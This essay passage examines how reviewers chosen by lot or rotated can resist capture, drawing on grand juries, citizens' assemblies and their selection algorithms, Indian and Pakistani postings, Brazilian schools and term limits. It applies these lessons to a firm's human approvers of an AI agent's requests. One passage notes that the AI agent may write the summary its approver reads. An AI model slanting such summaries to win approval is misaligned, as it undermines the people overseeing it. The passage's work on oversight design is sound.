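A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, and an indictment needs at least 12 votes. Grand jurors usually serve for up to 18 months, and under 28 U.S.C. § 1866 nobody can be required to serve on more than one grand jury in two years. Prosecutors have no peremptory challenges against grand jurors.

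Like the firm's approvers, grand jurors hear only from the side that wants approval. In Salon's *Unprecedented* (2026), the former federal judge John E. Jones III explains that the prosecutor chooses the evidence and no defence lawyer is present. The jurors need only find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime.

Grand juries have historically approved about 99.9% of the indictments that prosecutors requested, according to Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm's analysis. Jones could not remember a single refusal in almost 20 years as a judge.

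Since 2025, however, grand juries have repeatedly refused to indict people whom President Trump regards as enemies. In late 2025, grand jurors in Virginia refused to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general. In February 2026, a grand jury in Washington, D.C., refused to indict six Democratic lawmakers over a video telling soldiers they could disobey illegal orders. On 27 October, another Washington grand jury refused to charge Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, with lying to Congress in her testimony about Trump, as Sellers (2026) describes in *DOJ Fail (Again)*. Three days later, grand jurors there refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

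### Rubber stamp or reserve check

Grand jurors may have a 99.9% approval rate because they approve whatever a prosecutor puts in front of them. Or prosecutors may drop weak cases first, so that grand jurors who would reject a weak case rarely see one.

We can't tell which is right from the approval rate alone. Jurors would refuse one request in 1,000 if only one was weak and they caught it, or if 50 were weak and they missed 49.

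Prosecutors' own screening makes the reserve check plausible. Mondaq reports that federal prosecutors declined 22% to 26% of the cases referred to them between 2020 and 2023, though presumably not always because the evidence was weak. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors to bring charges only if the evidence will probably be enough to convict. Conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than probable cause, so a case that met the department's standard should almost always get past a grand jury.

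If prosecutors stop screening carefully, a grand jury that is a rubber stamp would approve the weak cases too, while one that serves as a reserve check would start refusing them. Mondaq says this screening has recently broken down for politically sensitive cases, and that the department reportedly stripped its Public Integrity Section of its role in overseeing investigations of elected officials. If so, the refusals are good evidence that grand jurors are not always a rubber stamp. They also show an advantage of jurors over appointed reviewers, since officials could sideline a section of their own department but could not bring these charges without a grand jury's vote.

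This evidence mostly concerns famous people, however. Jurors had probably heard on the news the arguments against charging the six lawmakers, which partly made up for the missing defence lawyer. They wouldn't have had that help with an unknown defendant, nor would the firm's approvers have it with an obscure contract. Grand juries also meet in secret, so outsiders can't count the weak cases they approved. Grand juries may well serve as a backup check in prominent cases but approve ordinary ones with little scrutiny.

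Politics may also explain the refusals, since Washington's residents mostly vote against Trump, but the refusals in Virginia suggest it isn't the only reason. Grand jurors also don't refuse every politically charged case. In Minnesota they approved charges against the former television anchor Don Lemon over his actions at a church, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Donald Trump's retributive DOJ agenda is destroyed*.

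It is also hard to say how much the lottery itself contributed. Grand jurors vote in secret and as a large group, and no prosecutor can dismiss them for refusing to indict. Appointed approvers with the same protections might have refused too, though whoever appointed them could have chosen people who wouldn't.

Prosecutors can take a refused case to another grand jury. They took the James case to grand juries in both Norfolk and Alexandria, and both refused. The earlier calculations about resubmitted requests assumed that panels differed only by chance. But if most people in the pool would see the same flaw in a request, a new panel will seldom help.

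## Citizens' assemblies and the people who run them

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who meet over several days or weekends to study a policy question and recommend what to do. Some assemblies have real decision-making power, but the vast majority have only informed other people's decisions, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*. Unlike jury service, taking part is voluntary, and nearly everyone invited declines.

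### From invitation to panel

Organisers choose the members in two stages. They first invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the panel by lot from those who accept. The panel has to meet quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2% to 5% of people are willing to take part. Volunteers also tend to be older and better educated than the public, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). If a town invites 10,000 people, 30% of whom have a degree, and 5% of the graduates accept but only 2% of the others, graduates will make up about 52% of the volunteers.

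| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteered | 150 | 140 |
| Average seats in a simple draw of 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Seats under a quota that matches the town | 12 | 28 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat under the quota | 8% | 20% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat under the quota | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The quota gives volunteers unequal chances, but this makes up for the unequal rates at which people volunteered.

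Quotas correct only the characteristics they cover. The 28 members without a degree may be unusual in other ways, since only one in 50 of the non-graduates volunteered. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began in 2019, had quotas for age, gender, education, job, region and type of area, but not for opinions about the climate. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) found in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* that the convention's members were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people than the public was.

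### Four aims of a fair draw

With one quota, organisers can draw separately from each group. With six or seven overlapping quotas, finding a valid panel is a hard computing problem, and the method they use affects who gets a seat. An older algorithm called Legacy picked people one at a time and avoided anyone likely to break a quota later. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of a seat was 6.4%, but Legacy gave some volunteers at most 0.03%. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues designed a replacement called Leximin (*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, 2021). It raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same assembly, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%.

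Quotas also reward people who lie about themselves. Suppose the firm draws panels of three from its 60 eligible employees and requires exactly one of the four contracts lawyers on each panel. Each lawyer has a 25% chance of a seat, and everyone else has a chance of less than 4%. An employee who falsely claims to be a contracts lawyer raises his chance to 20%. The firm can check the claim against its own records, but assemblies rely on what volunteers report. Leximin makes the problem worse because it raises low chances without limiting high ones, so a volunteer who correctly guesses which characteristics are scarce can guarantee himself a seat.

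An alternative called Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which discourages lying but leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises this sum:

highest chance / average chance + γ × (average chance / lowest chance)

The number γ sets how much weight the lowest chance gets. Suppose γ is 1 and the average chance is 10%. A draw with chances from 5% to 100% scores 10 + 2 = 12, while one with chances from 4% to 25% scores 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Goldilocks therefore selects the second draw, although its lowest chance is slightly lower.

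The public may also want proof that the organisers did not pick the panel themselves. Organisers can provide it by publishing an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 valid panels and drawing one of them live. A volunteer who appears on 80 of the panels can see that he has an 8% chance of being chosen.

A draw can give everyone an equal chance of selection and still be partly predictable. If the firm sorted its 60 employees into 20 fixed panels of three and drew one panel, each employee would have a 5% chance of selection, the same as in a free draw from all 34,220 possible panels. But a supplier who knew the fixed panels and bribed two members of one would have a 5% chance of a friendly majority. In a free draw, the chance that the same two people would both be selected is only 0.17%.

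Entropy measures this difference. For a draw in which each panel has probability p, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all panels. It is 4.3 bits for the fixed panels and 15.1 bits for the free draw. Leximin and Goldilocks spread the chances over relatively few panels, so their entropy is low. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, which gives the highest entropy the quotas allow. Organisers could get the same result by drawing names at random and starting again whenever a panel broke a quota, but this would take far too long. The algorithm instead counts the valid panels and then goes through the volunteers one by one. If 60% of the remaining valid panels include a certain volunteer, it adds her with a probability of 60%.

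De Azevedo and Gölz tested the algorithm on 86 real lotteries, and it produced a panel within 20 minutes in 78 of them. They could compare all four methods on 47 of the lotteries, and the table gives the lowest chance of selection that any volunteer had in the median lottery of those 47.

| Method | What it does | Lowest chance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Adds people one by one | 0.1% | Almost excludes some volunteers |
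| Leximin | Raises the lowest chances | 5.2% | A false answer can secure a seat |
| Goldilocks | Limits very low and very high chances | 5.0% | Uses relatively few panels |
| Maximum entropy | Makes every valid panel equally likely | 0.8% | Leaves some volunteers little chance |

Maximum entropy selection resists false answers well under certain assumptions, but it conflicts with giving people equal chances of selection and with letting the public check the draw. With a pool of 1,000 people, organisers would have to publish about 10,000 panels to be 99% sure that nobody's chance was off by more than 2.5 percentage points. A briber could also learn from any published list which panels are still possible, if he can work out who is on them.

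Strict quotas limit all of these methods. In at least half of the 47 lotteries, one or more volunteers were virtually certain to get a seat whichever method the organisers used. The more kinds of expertise the firm required on each panel, the easier it would be to guess who would be chosen.

A standing assembly can also balance its seats over time. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, along with panels whose members change. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how to represent small groups across a series of panels. A group with 10% of the population deserves less than half a seat on one panel of four, but four seats over ten such panels. The firm could use this approach to include its smaller departments, although a supplier who kept count of past seats would know which department was due one.

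### Whether members learn enough

Assemblies often judge technical questions, and surveys suggest that what members hear can change their minds. *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports answers from 15 jurors before they met and 13 afterwards. The share who thought the PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, was useful fell from 71% to 31%, and the share who would recommend it to a relative fell from 60% to 15%. The jurors may have understood the evidence against routine testing, or deferred to the experts who presented it. A few said afterwards that they still lacked the information to answer the question.

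In other surveys, members report whether they learned anything. In *Evaluating the Quality and Impact of Online Patient Forums in Genomic Data Governance*, 17 of 19 participants said they had understood the presentations from the start. But someone who misunderstood a presentation without realizing it would give the same answer. Self-reports also don't measure how much people knew beforehand or whether they could apply what they learned to a new case. People who drop out or stop answering may have found the material harder than those who kept answering did. At the French convention, up to 136 members answered the researchers' survey in the first session, but about 65 did in the seventh.

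A test of knowledge is better evidence. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* describes a test of 13 factual questions that researchers scored at four points in time. A good score still would not show that someone can find a flaw in a proposal. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting bad requests, which would measure this ability more directly in approvers.

Members also need the right information in time. The French convention's task was to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Its technical advisers rated each measure's impact only roughly, from low to high, and members got these ratings days before the final vote. Nobody had estimated the measures' combined effect, so even a member who understood everything could not have known whether they would meet the target.

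### Who ran the French climate convention

President Macron announced the convention after months of protests that began partly over a planned carbon tax rise. The prime minister set its question and named two people from think tanks to chair the committee that would run it. They appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. The committee chose 19 technical advisers and six legal advisers, and divided the subject into five themes. Convention members had two seats on the committee, and different members filled them from session to session. The other 15 seats apparently did not rotate, so the professionals had far more time to learn how the process worked.

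The staff also worked on the text of the proposals between sessions. The facilitators who led the discussions compiled the members' ideas, the technical advisers assessed them, and the legal advisers rewrote them in legal language. The members started the next session from that version.

Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, conclude that the committee strongly influenced how members saw the issues but left them free to choose. Members took the carbon tax off the agenda and voted down a proposal for a 28-hour working week. They approved the other 149 measures, most of them by at least 85%. Those margins could mean that members had reached agreement themselves or that the staff had steered them towards it. No second assembly considered the same question under different organisers, so we can't separate the two explanations. The committee had also invited the researchers, though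 through an open call.

In Florence, those in power influenced a lottery by controlling whose names went into the bags. The organisers of an assembly can influence its decisions even if the pool and the draw are fair. In the firm, whoever writes the summary of a request has a similar influence over the approver, and the writer may be the AI agent requesting approval.

The government also made the final decision on the proposals. Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three and the government reworked others in its bill. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

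### Bagg's case for narrow oversight

Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks the influence of organisers is a strong reason not to let citizens chosen by lot make laws. Lawmakers have to decide which problems to deal with and how to weigh them against each other, and a newcomer would need years to learn how. If members served that long, they would form factions and develop political careers, like elected politicians. If they served briefly, they would depend on the people who trained them, and powerful interests would try to win over the trainers instead.

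Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries, which would review particular decisions by officials for signs of capture. For example, a jury could review every defence contract above a certain value. After hearing from an advocate on each side, the jury would answer a yes-or-no question under a standard set in advance. The jurors would need days of preparation, and most of their information would come from people who openly took sides. Service would be compulsory, which would reduce the skew that comes from relying on volunteers.

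He sees three advantages over career officials: nobody can influence who gets the job, jurors have no career that a company could help or harm, and they don't share the blind spots of a political class. The firm would get the first advantage by drawing its approvers at random from the 60 employees. It would largely lose the second, because employees want promotions and may hope for a job with a supplier.

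Approving or refusing an AI agent's request is closer to Bagg's narrow task than to lawmaking. But approvers, like grand jurors, usually hear only one side, and the firm may not have written down what counts as a good reason to refuse. The firm could fix both problems by paying someone to argue against the largest requests and setting a standard for each type of request.

Some of Bagg's objections to lawmaking by randomly chosen citizens come from earlier critics. Bagg reports that Landa and Pevnick expect these lawmakers to become open to influence trading if they serve for long, and to depend on facilitators if they serve briefly. Umbers, Bagg adds, expects the facilitators to become targets for capture. On accountability, Bagg points out that elections give opponents of a policy a clear way to change it.

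The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects more broadly that assemblies are "democratic shortcuts" that bypass the wider public if governments rely on them too much, according to Giraudet and colleagues. The French convention gives her some support, since it won little public backing and its members voted against putting most of their eligible proposals to a referendum. Ireland's governments did hold referendums after citizens' assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two of three.

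Narrow oversight partly answers Lafont's objection, because jurors would apply standards that elected lawmakers had set. But as with other bodies chosen by lot, nobody would have to answer for a careless decision. Bagg is most worried that another body with a veto would block useful reforms. He argues from theory and from related institutions such as trial juries, so his proposal still needs a practical test.

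### What assemblies could do for AI

DemocracyNext, an organisation that advocates citizens' assemblies, wants selection by lot to be one of the principles behind AI governance, partly because it rotates the responsibility for decisions. A proposal from 2026 is more specific about what assemblies should do:

| Task | Role of the assembly |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will accept | Deliberate and set the aims |
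| Find out what caused a technical incident | None, because this needs speed, specialists and information that may be dangerous to share |
| Respond to an emergency | Agree beforehand on what officials may do |
| Judge whether institutions acted properly | Review their conduct afterwards |

Bagg's argument supports using assemblies to review conduct more than it supports using them to set values. A review can be narrow if the assembly has clear standards, but setting values is open-ended, so the organisers' choice of questions and experts would matter a great deal, as it did in France.

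People who approve AI actions decide before the action, often within hours, and may get dozens of requests a day. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate took nine months and cost 6.7 million euros to produce 149 proposals. A firm could have employees chosen by lot decide once a year which kinds of action need approval, and have a different group review a random sample of past approvals. Trained approvers would still handle the daily requests.

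## Transfers of civil servants in personnel records

Rotation that is meant to protect approvers from suppliers can make them dependent on whoever runs it. An employee who refuses a request has to think about her next post, unlike a member of a citizens' assembly, who goes home when it ends. Suppose a firm's sales director wants a contract that the contracts approver has refused. He can't overrule her or cut her pay, but if he decides where she goes at the next rotation, he can send her to an office where nobody wants to work. The other approvers will see that the same could happen to them if they refuse him.

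Many governments have this problem because politicians can't dismiss civil servants but can transfer them. Personnel records show who moved, when, and to what kind of post.

### Moving officials who can't be dismissed

Officers of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) hold the most important administrative jobs in India's states, and one officer may run a district of 1.5 million people. Most officers enter through a national examination, independent commissions set their pay, and state politicians cannot dismiss or demote them. But a state's chief minister, who heads its government, controls which posts they hold.

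Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, studied the careers of 2,802 officers in 19 states between 1980 and 2004. They asked officers which departments were the most desirable. Finance was among them because it controls the other departments' budgets. Education can take up a fifth of a state's spending, but it was not among them because most of that money goes to teachers' salaries, which leaves officers little to decide. Most officers would see a move from finance to youth affairs as a demotion, even though it is formally a lateral move.

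Officers stayed in a post for 16 months on average, although official recommendations called for three to five years. Each year, 53% of them started a new post. A new chief minister raised this share by about five percentage points, and most of the extra moves came in the first four months. Changes of chief minister between elections had nearly the same effect as those after elections, so governments were not just delaying routine moves until an expected handover of power. *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?* (2007), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that transfers also rise in election years, and that incoming governments are much more likely to be responsible than outgoing ones trying to influence the vote.

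Iyer and Mani looked at the officers who run districts to test whether new chief ministers move people to gain control or just to build a team they work well with. After a new chief minister took office, an officer's chance of a transfer rose by 13.8 percentage points if none of the district's state legislators belonged to the chief minister's party, compared with 3.7 points, which could have been chance, if all of them did. A chief minister who only wanted compatible colleagues would have no reason to treat these districts differently, whereas one who wanted control would care more about the officer where he had no local allies.

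But these political moves are a small part of the total. States got a new chief minister about once every three years, so the five extra points account for fewer than two of the 53 points in an average year. Other transfers may also have been political, since a chief minister can punish an officer at any time, but we can't tell from the study how many were.

### Two ways to a good post

In Iyer and Mani's model, a junior officer can build a career through skill or through loyalty to a party. Politicians want skilled officers in important posts because such officers get more done, but a skilled officer follows her own judgement. If a state has money for seven schools, she will put them where children need them, while a loyal officer will put all seven where the politician wants them. So politicians give some important posts to less able but loyal officers. Knowing this, some junior officers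 put less effort into learning the job.

The records fit much of this account. When a new chief minister arrived, transfers rose about 45% less for officers who had ranked in the top 20 of their intake. These officers also spent more weeks in training, especially abroad, and senior civil servants were more likely to judge them fit for high office in the central government. But over their careers they held no more important posts than their colleagues did.

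Iyer and Mani used caste to measure loyalty in Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand, where parties appealed to particular castes. An officer was nearly seven percentage points more likely to hold an important post when the chief minister's party drew its support from the officer's caste. This compares the same officer under different governments, so his ability can't explain the difference. The result shows that officers benefit from closeness to the ruling party, but because they don't choose their caste, it is only indirect evidence that they cultivate loyalty. Iyer and Mani also didn't observe how much more training officers would have done if their posts had been secure.

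The firm could have the same problem with its approvers. If the approvers who please the sales director get the best posts, new approvers will learn what he likes before they learn to understand an indemnity clause.

### Posts for sale

Control over postings can also be worth money. Around 1980, some of the engineers who ran canals in one southern Indian state collected large illegal sums from farmers who needed water and from building contractors. They passed part of the money to senior officers and politicians. The system depended on transfers, because politicians could sell the lucrative posts and remove an engineer who paid too little or refused favours to their contractor backers. An engineer who had bought his post then had to recover the price, like the customs officers in Benin. There were signs of the same trade in other Indian states, but these accounts describe how it worked and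 don't measure how common it was.

India's irrigation rules were meant to keep canal patrollers from becoming too close to the villages they served. South Korea's rules did almost the opposite by giving the job to local people, who would suffer from a water shortage along with the farmers around them. A Korean patroller had friends he could favour, but his neighbours would notice if he did the job badly. The firm could try something similar by having someone from customer support approve releases, since that person will have to answer the complaints if a release goes wrong.

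### A choice of post as a reward

Officials might work harder in the hope of a good post, just as the fear of a bad one can make them obedient. In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) tested this with property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. Each inspector covers an area of 2,000 to 10,000 properties. He finds the properties, works out what each owner owes and collects the money. Many people think inspectors collude with taxpayers. The tax department already moved about a third of its inspectors each year, but the process was opaque and open to political influence.

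The researchers put the areas into groups of about ten within the same city, so nobody would have to move house, and chose some of the groups by lot for a new scheme:

1. At the start of the tax year, the inspectors learned that their results would decide their next posts.
2. At the end of the year, the department ranked the inspectors in each group by how much they had increased either the tax they collected or the tax they assessed.
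3. The top inspector got his first choice of area, the second got his first choice of those left, and so on.

Under this system, an inspector gains nothing by lying about his preferences, because when his turn comes he gets the best area still available on his list. He also can't improve his position by pleasing a manager, since the ranking depends on a measure that everyone knows in advance.

In the first year, inspectors in the scheme collected about 5% more than the others. Revenue elsewhere grew by about 12%, so the scheme raised the growth rate by roughly two fifths. Inspectors who joined in the second year collected 8% to 10% more, depending on the method of comparison. An earlier bonus scheme in the same department raised revenue by a similar amount but nearly doubled the tax staff's wages.

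These gains came before the scheme had moved anyone, so they show the effect of promising a choice, not of moving people. Before the trial, 53% of inspectors ranked their current area first, so for about half of them the reward was being allowed to stay. Khan and colleagues estimate that the moves themselves lowered revenue by about 6%, though this figure is uncertain. To test whether moving helps, they would have had to move some inspectors at random without offering a reward.

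The gains lasted after the scheme ended. In the second year, inspectors' areas that had been in the scheme only for the first year brought in about 11% more than the others. One reason is that inspectors had added new properties to the tax rolls, and the owners kept paying. The best inspectors had also tended to choose areas with a large tax base, where good work brings in more money. The same scheme might work less well in a school system, because the best teachers could all choose the schools that need them least.

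Repeating the scheme worked less well. Collections in areas that were in it for both years were only about 4% higher than in areas that were never in it. The inspectors may have learned who wanted which area and realised that extra effort wouldn't change what they got. Having to compete again for a post they had just won may also have discouraged them. Khan and colleagues suggest using such schemes every few years.

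A firm that wanted to copy this would need a good measure of an approver's work. It could plant bad requests among sound ones and rank approvers by how well they told the two apart, provided that nobody with a stake in the requests chose which ones to plant. Ranking approvers by how many requests they approved or refused would reward them for approving or refusing everything.

### What turnover cost Brazilian schools

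In Brazil, mayors control most primary schools. About 60% of the headmasters in these schools are political appointees. Two thirds of the teachers have secure jobs, but the municipality can transfer them to another school. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) uses the elections of 2008 and 2012 to study what happens when a new party takes over.

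The researchers compared towns where the ruling party had barely lost with towns where it had barely won, since which of the two happened was nearly random. Comparing all the towns that changed party with all those that didn't would be misleading, as voters may throw out a party because the schools are already getting worse.

A year after the election, the share of headmasters who had been replaced was 28 percentage points higher in towns with a new party, and the share of teachers was 11 points higher. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a drop about a third as large as the gain from successful measures such as smaller classes. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control showed no such changes, which makes a local recession or crime wave an unlikely cause. Spending on education didn't fall either. The version that Akhtari and colleagues published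 in 2022 found upheaval in other municipal services too, and a replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results for schools.

The fall in test scores shows that disruption does harm, but a planned rotation might do less. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this explains only part of the fall. Staff also reported less training and less cooperation with each other, which suggests that breaking up a team is harmful in itself. Many of the changes also came at once, soon after the election. A firm could avoid this by replacing one of its six approvers every four months instead of all six in January, so that each change leaves five people who can explain an old refusal.

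The study also can't show whether turnover made headmasters more honest. Poor families in Brazil receive a cash benefit only if their children attend 85% of school days, and headmasters have some say over which absences count. Someone could capture that power, and it gives local politicians a reason to want their own people in the post. Test scores would not show whether a new headmaster used that power more fairly than the old one.

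The Indian evidence that turnover does harm is weaker. Iyer and Mani found no clear difference in immunisation or road building between districts with many political transfers and districts with few. Poverty did fall more slowly between 1987 and 1999 where such transfers were more common, but they consider this only suggestive, because something else could have caused both.

### Limits on the power to transfer

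A guaranteed minimum time in post would stop a politician from moving an official the day after she refuses him. When India's central government consulted the states on a draft law that included a two-year minimum, 11 agreed to it for the officers who run districts and 10 refused. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered a minimum tenure for civil servants.

Large reshuffles have continued since then. *Governance Shuffle*, from the Indian research and advocacy group CUTS, reports that Rajasthan transferred 62 IAS officers in June 2025, including 11 who ran districts. Tamil Nadu moved 55 in the same month and said it did so to improve performance. These numbers alone don't prove that the states broke the rule, because some of the officers may already have served the minimum term. Measuring compliance would require knowing how long each officer had been in the post.

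Even a minimum term that everyone obeys gives limited protection. Suppose officers normally serve three years, with their starting dates spread evenly, and nobody can move them in the first two. A new chief minister could still move a third of them on his first day. The others would know that he will choose their next post, so they would have a reason to please him long before their two years were over. A minimum term also protects bad officials. A firm that set one for its approvers would need an exception for misconduct, or it would have to keep an approver who acted on a supplier's hint in his third week. A manager could then abuse that exception.

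Another remedy is to let an independent board decide on transfers, or at least review them. Iyer and Mani suggest making the politician justify his choice of officer in a review, because this would make it harder to give important posts to less able people. But a chief minister who appoints the board can choose members who will accept his reasons. In the firm, the reviewers should come from outside the departments that submit requests, and they should check whether the approver recently refused something important to the manager who wants to move her.

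When transfers follow a schedule fixed in advance, officials can't choose when to move a civil servant, but they can still choose where to send her. India uses a rule to assign new officers of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) to states at the start of their careers. The government takes recruits in order of rank and gives them their home state if they have asked for it and the state has room under several quotas. Otherwise they go to the next available state in alphabetical order. Politicians find it very hard to influence the result. But once an officer reaches her state, the chief minister can move her from post to post as he likes.

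The firm could apply a rule of this kind to every move. Each approver would serve a fixed term, then move to a post drawn at random from those she is qualified for. The sales director could then no longer use postings to punish or reward her. But the firm would give up the incentive that worked in Punjab, because an approver who did excellent work would have the same chance of a bad post as one who didn't.

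## Term-limit laws for elected officials

Politicians hope for another term, much as civil servants hope for a good next post. Term-limit laws rule out another term from a known date, so researchers can test whether officials behave worse when good work can't keep them in office.

The American states allow comparisons that the history of a single city doesn't. Niemi and Rulison (2011) report in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* that 21 states limited their legislators' terms in the early 1990s and that six of them later lost the limits through repeal or court rulings. The limits range from six to 12 years and took effect at different times, from 1996 in California and Maine to 2010 in Nevada. If attendance falls in a state when its limits take effect but not in Texas, which has no term limits, a national trend is an unlikely cause.

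Since 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve up to two terms in a row, so researchers can compare mayors who can run again with mayors who can't, in the same year and under the same national laws.

### Brazilian mayors who could not run again

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing the federal money they had received since 2001. Because the choice was random, corrupt municipalities were no more likely to be audited than honest ones. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the reports on 476 municipalities to measure rigged purchasing, theft and inflated bills.

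Corruption affected 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimated that corruption was 27% lower under first-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 for an average town. After they adjusted for differences between towns and mayors, the gap was 2.7 percentage points.

The lottery did not decide which towns had a second-term mayor, so the gap could have other causes. Ferraz and Finan checked three of them:

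| Other possible cause | Comparison that addresses it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that re-elect their mayor are different | Towns where the mayor narrowly won or narrowly lost in 2000 | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| Mayors who win twice are abler, perhaps also at stealing | Second-term mayors and first-term mayors who later won again | 4.0 |
| Mayors learn to steal | Second-term mayors and first-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 |

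The gap survived in all three, although the lowest estimate in the first row could be due to chance.

The prospect of re-election made no difference to violations that voters were unlikely to notice, such as buying school supplies with too few bidders but still delivering them. It also mattered little in towns with local media, but in towns without them, corruption was nine percentage points lower under first-term mayors than under mayors who could not run again. Only about one town in six had no local media, so this estimate rests on few cases, but it suggests that outside scrutiny can restrain officials who cannot run again.

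A mayor who stole in 2001 had no reason to expect an audit, because the audit programme started more than two years into the term. The loan officers in Argentina, by contrast, expected a successor to read their files.

### Legislators in their last term

Officials can also do less work in their last permitted term. This is hard to test because legislators who reach that term have already won several elections and may have been unusually hard-working from the start. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, therefore compared each legislator's last term with the same person's earlier terms. They subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues who could still run. Their main sample has 4,642 legislators from states that allow at least three terms.

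In their last term, legislators missed about 12.7% of recorded votes instead of 10%. They sponsored 1.6 fewer bills, from an average of 27. Their score on an index of committee work, which gives more points for chairing a committee, was about 8% lower. A combined measure of their activity fell by 0.24 standard deviations.

The fall shrinks to 0.09 when term-limited legislators are compared with others who have served equally long, which allows for the possibility that newer members are still improving quickly. It grows to 0.41 when they are compared with legislators in New York and Texas, where nobody faces a limit. All the estimates show a fall. It was larger in states with a lifetime ban than in those where a legislator can return after sitting out a term.

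A drop in legislators' visible activity isn't always a loss. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that legislators in seven states brought less state money to their own districts when they could not run again, which may be good for the rest of the state. In a survey reported in *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell similarly found that legislators with term limits spent less time winning projects for their districts and gave more weight to their conscience and the needs of the whole state. Fouirnaies and Hall add that last-term legislators may do useful work that their data don't measure. They found no sign that these legislators moved towards more extreme or more moderate positions.

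### What long service adds

An official in a last term has less reason to try, but has also survived an election and gained experience. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separates these two effects with a model in which some politicians are competent and others aren't. Incompetent politicians always fail, while competent ones always succeed if they try hard and sometimes succeed if they don't. Competent politicians try hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only those who succeed.

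Suppose half of all candidates are competent, and a competent politician who doesn't try succeeds 60% of the time. If nobody loses their competence and trying is worth the effort whenever re-election is possible, the model gives these results:

| Official | Share who are competent | Do they try hard? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to one term | 50% | No | 30% |
| First of two permitted terms | 50% | Yes | 50% |
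| Second of two permitted terms | 100% | No | 60% |
| Second term, no limit | 100% | Yes | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in effort, so the 20-point gap between them is the accountability effect. The first and third rows differ only in competence, so the 30-point gap between them is the competence effect. An official in the last of two terms can therefore do better than a newcomer who is trying harder.

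Alt and colleagues measured both effects in 14 states that changed from one permitted term for governors to two. They used data from 1950 to 2000 and compared governors with those who had been limited to a single term:

| Outcome | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
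| Cost of borrowing | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 points higher, possibly by chance |

The two effects are about the same size, which explains why an earlier finding faded. Besley and Case found in 1995 that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more, but the difference faded when they added later years. In the meantime, many states had started to allow a second term, so more of the governors in their last term had already been reelected once.

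Lower taxes and spending are a debatable sign of good government. A second permitted term may also attract better candidates, which would exaggerate the competence effect, though Alt and colleagues found no significant rise in governors' earlier political experience. They also can't separate how much competence comes from voters removing weak governors and how much from what the others learn in office. A firm that limits its approvers' terms would want to know which matters more, because it can screen candidates before appointing them but can't give them six years of experience in advance.

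### Whether influence moves to people who stay

When experienced legislators leave, people who know more than the new members may gain influence. Niemi and Rulison report that 84% of Michigan's state senators were new at one point, although new senators have often served in the lower house. Athens relied on public slaves for continuity, but in a state capital the experienced people include governors, civil servants, legislative staff and lobbyists, all of whom can use what they know.

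Researchers disagree about who gains:

| Source | Who gains influence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues' book | Governors and possibly legislative staff, at the expense of majority party leaders | Survey of legislators |
| *A look at term limits*, on a study by the National Conference of State Legislatures and others | Governors and the executive branch | Study of several states |
| Opponents of term limits, as Niemi and Rulison describe them | Governors, career officials and lobbyists | Argument from experience |
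| Cato Institute, a think tank that favours term limits | Not lobbyists, who have to build new relationships | Reports from Maine, Michigan and Ohio |

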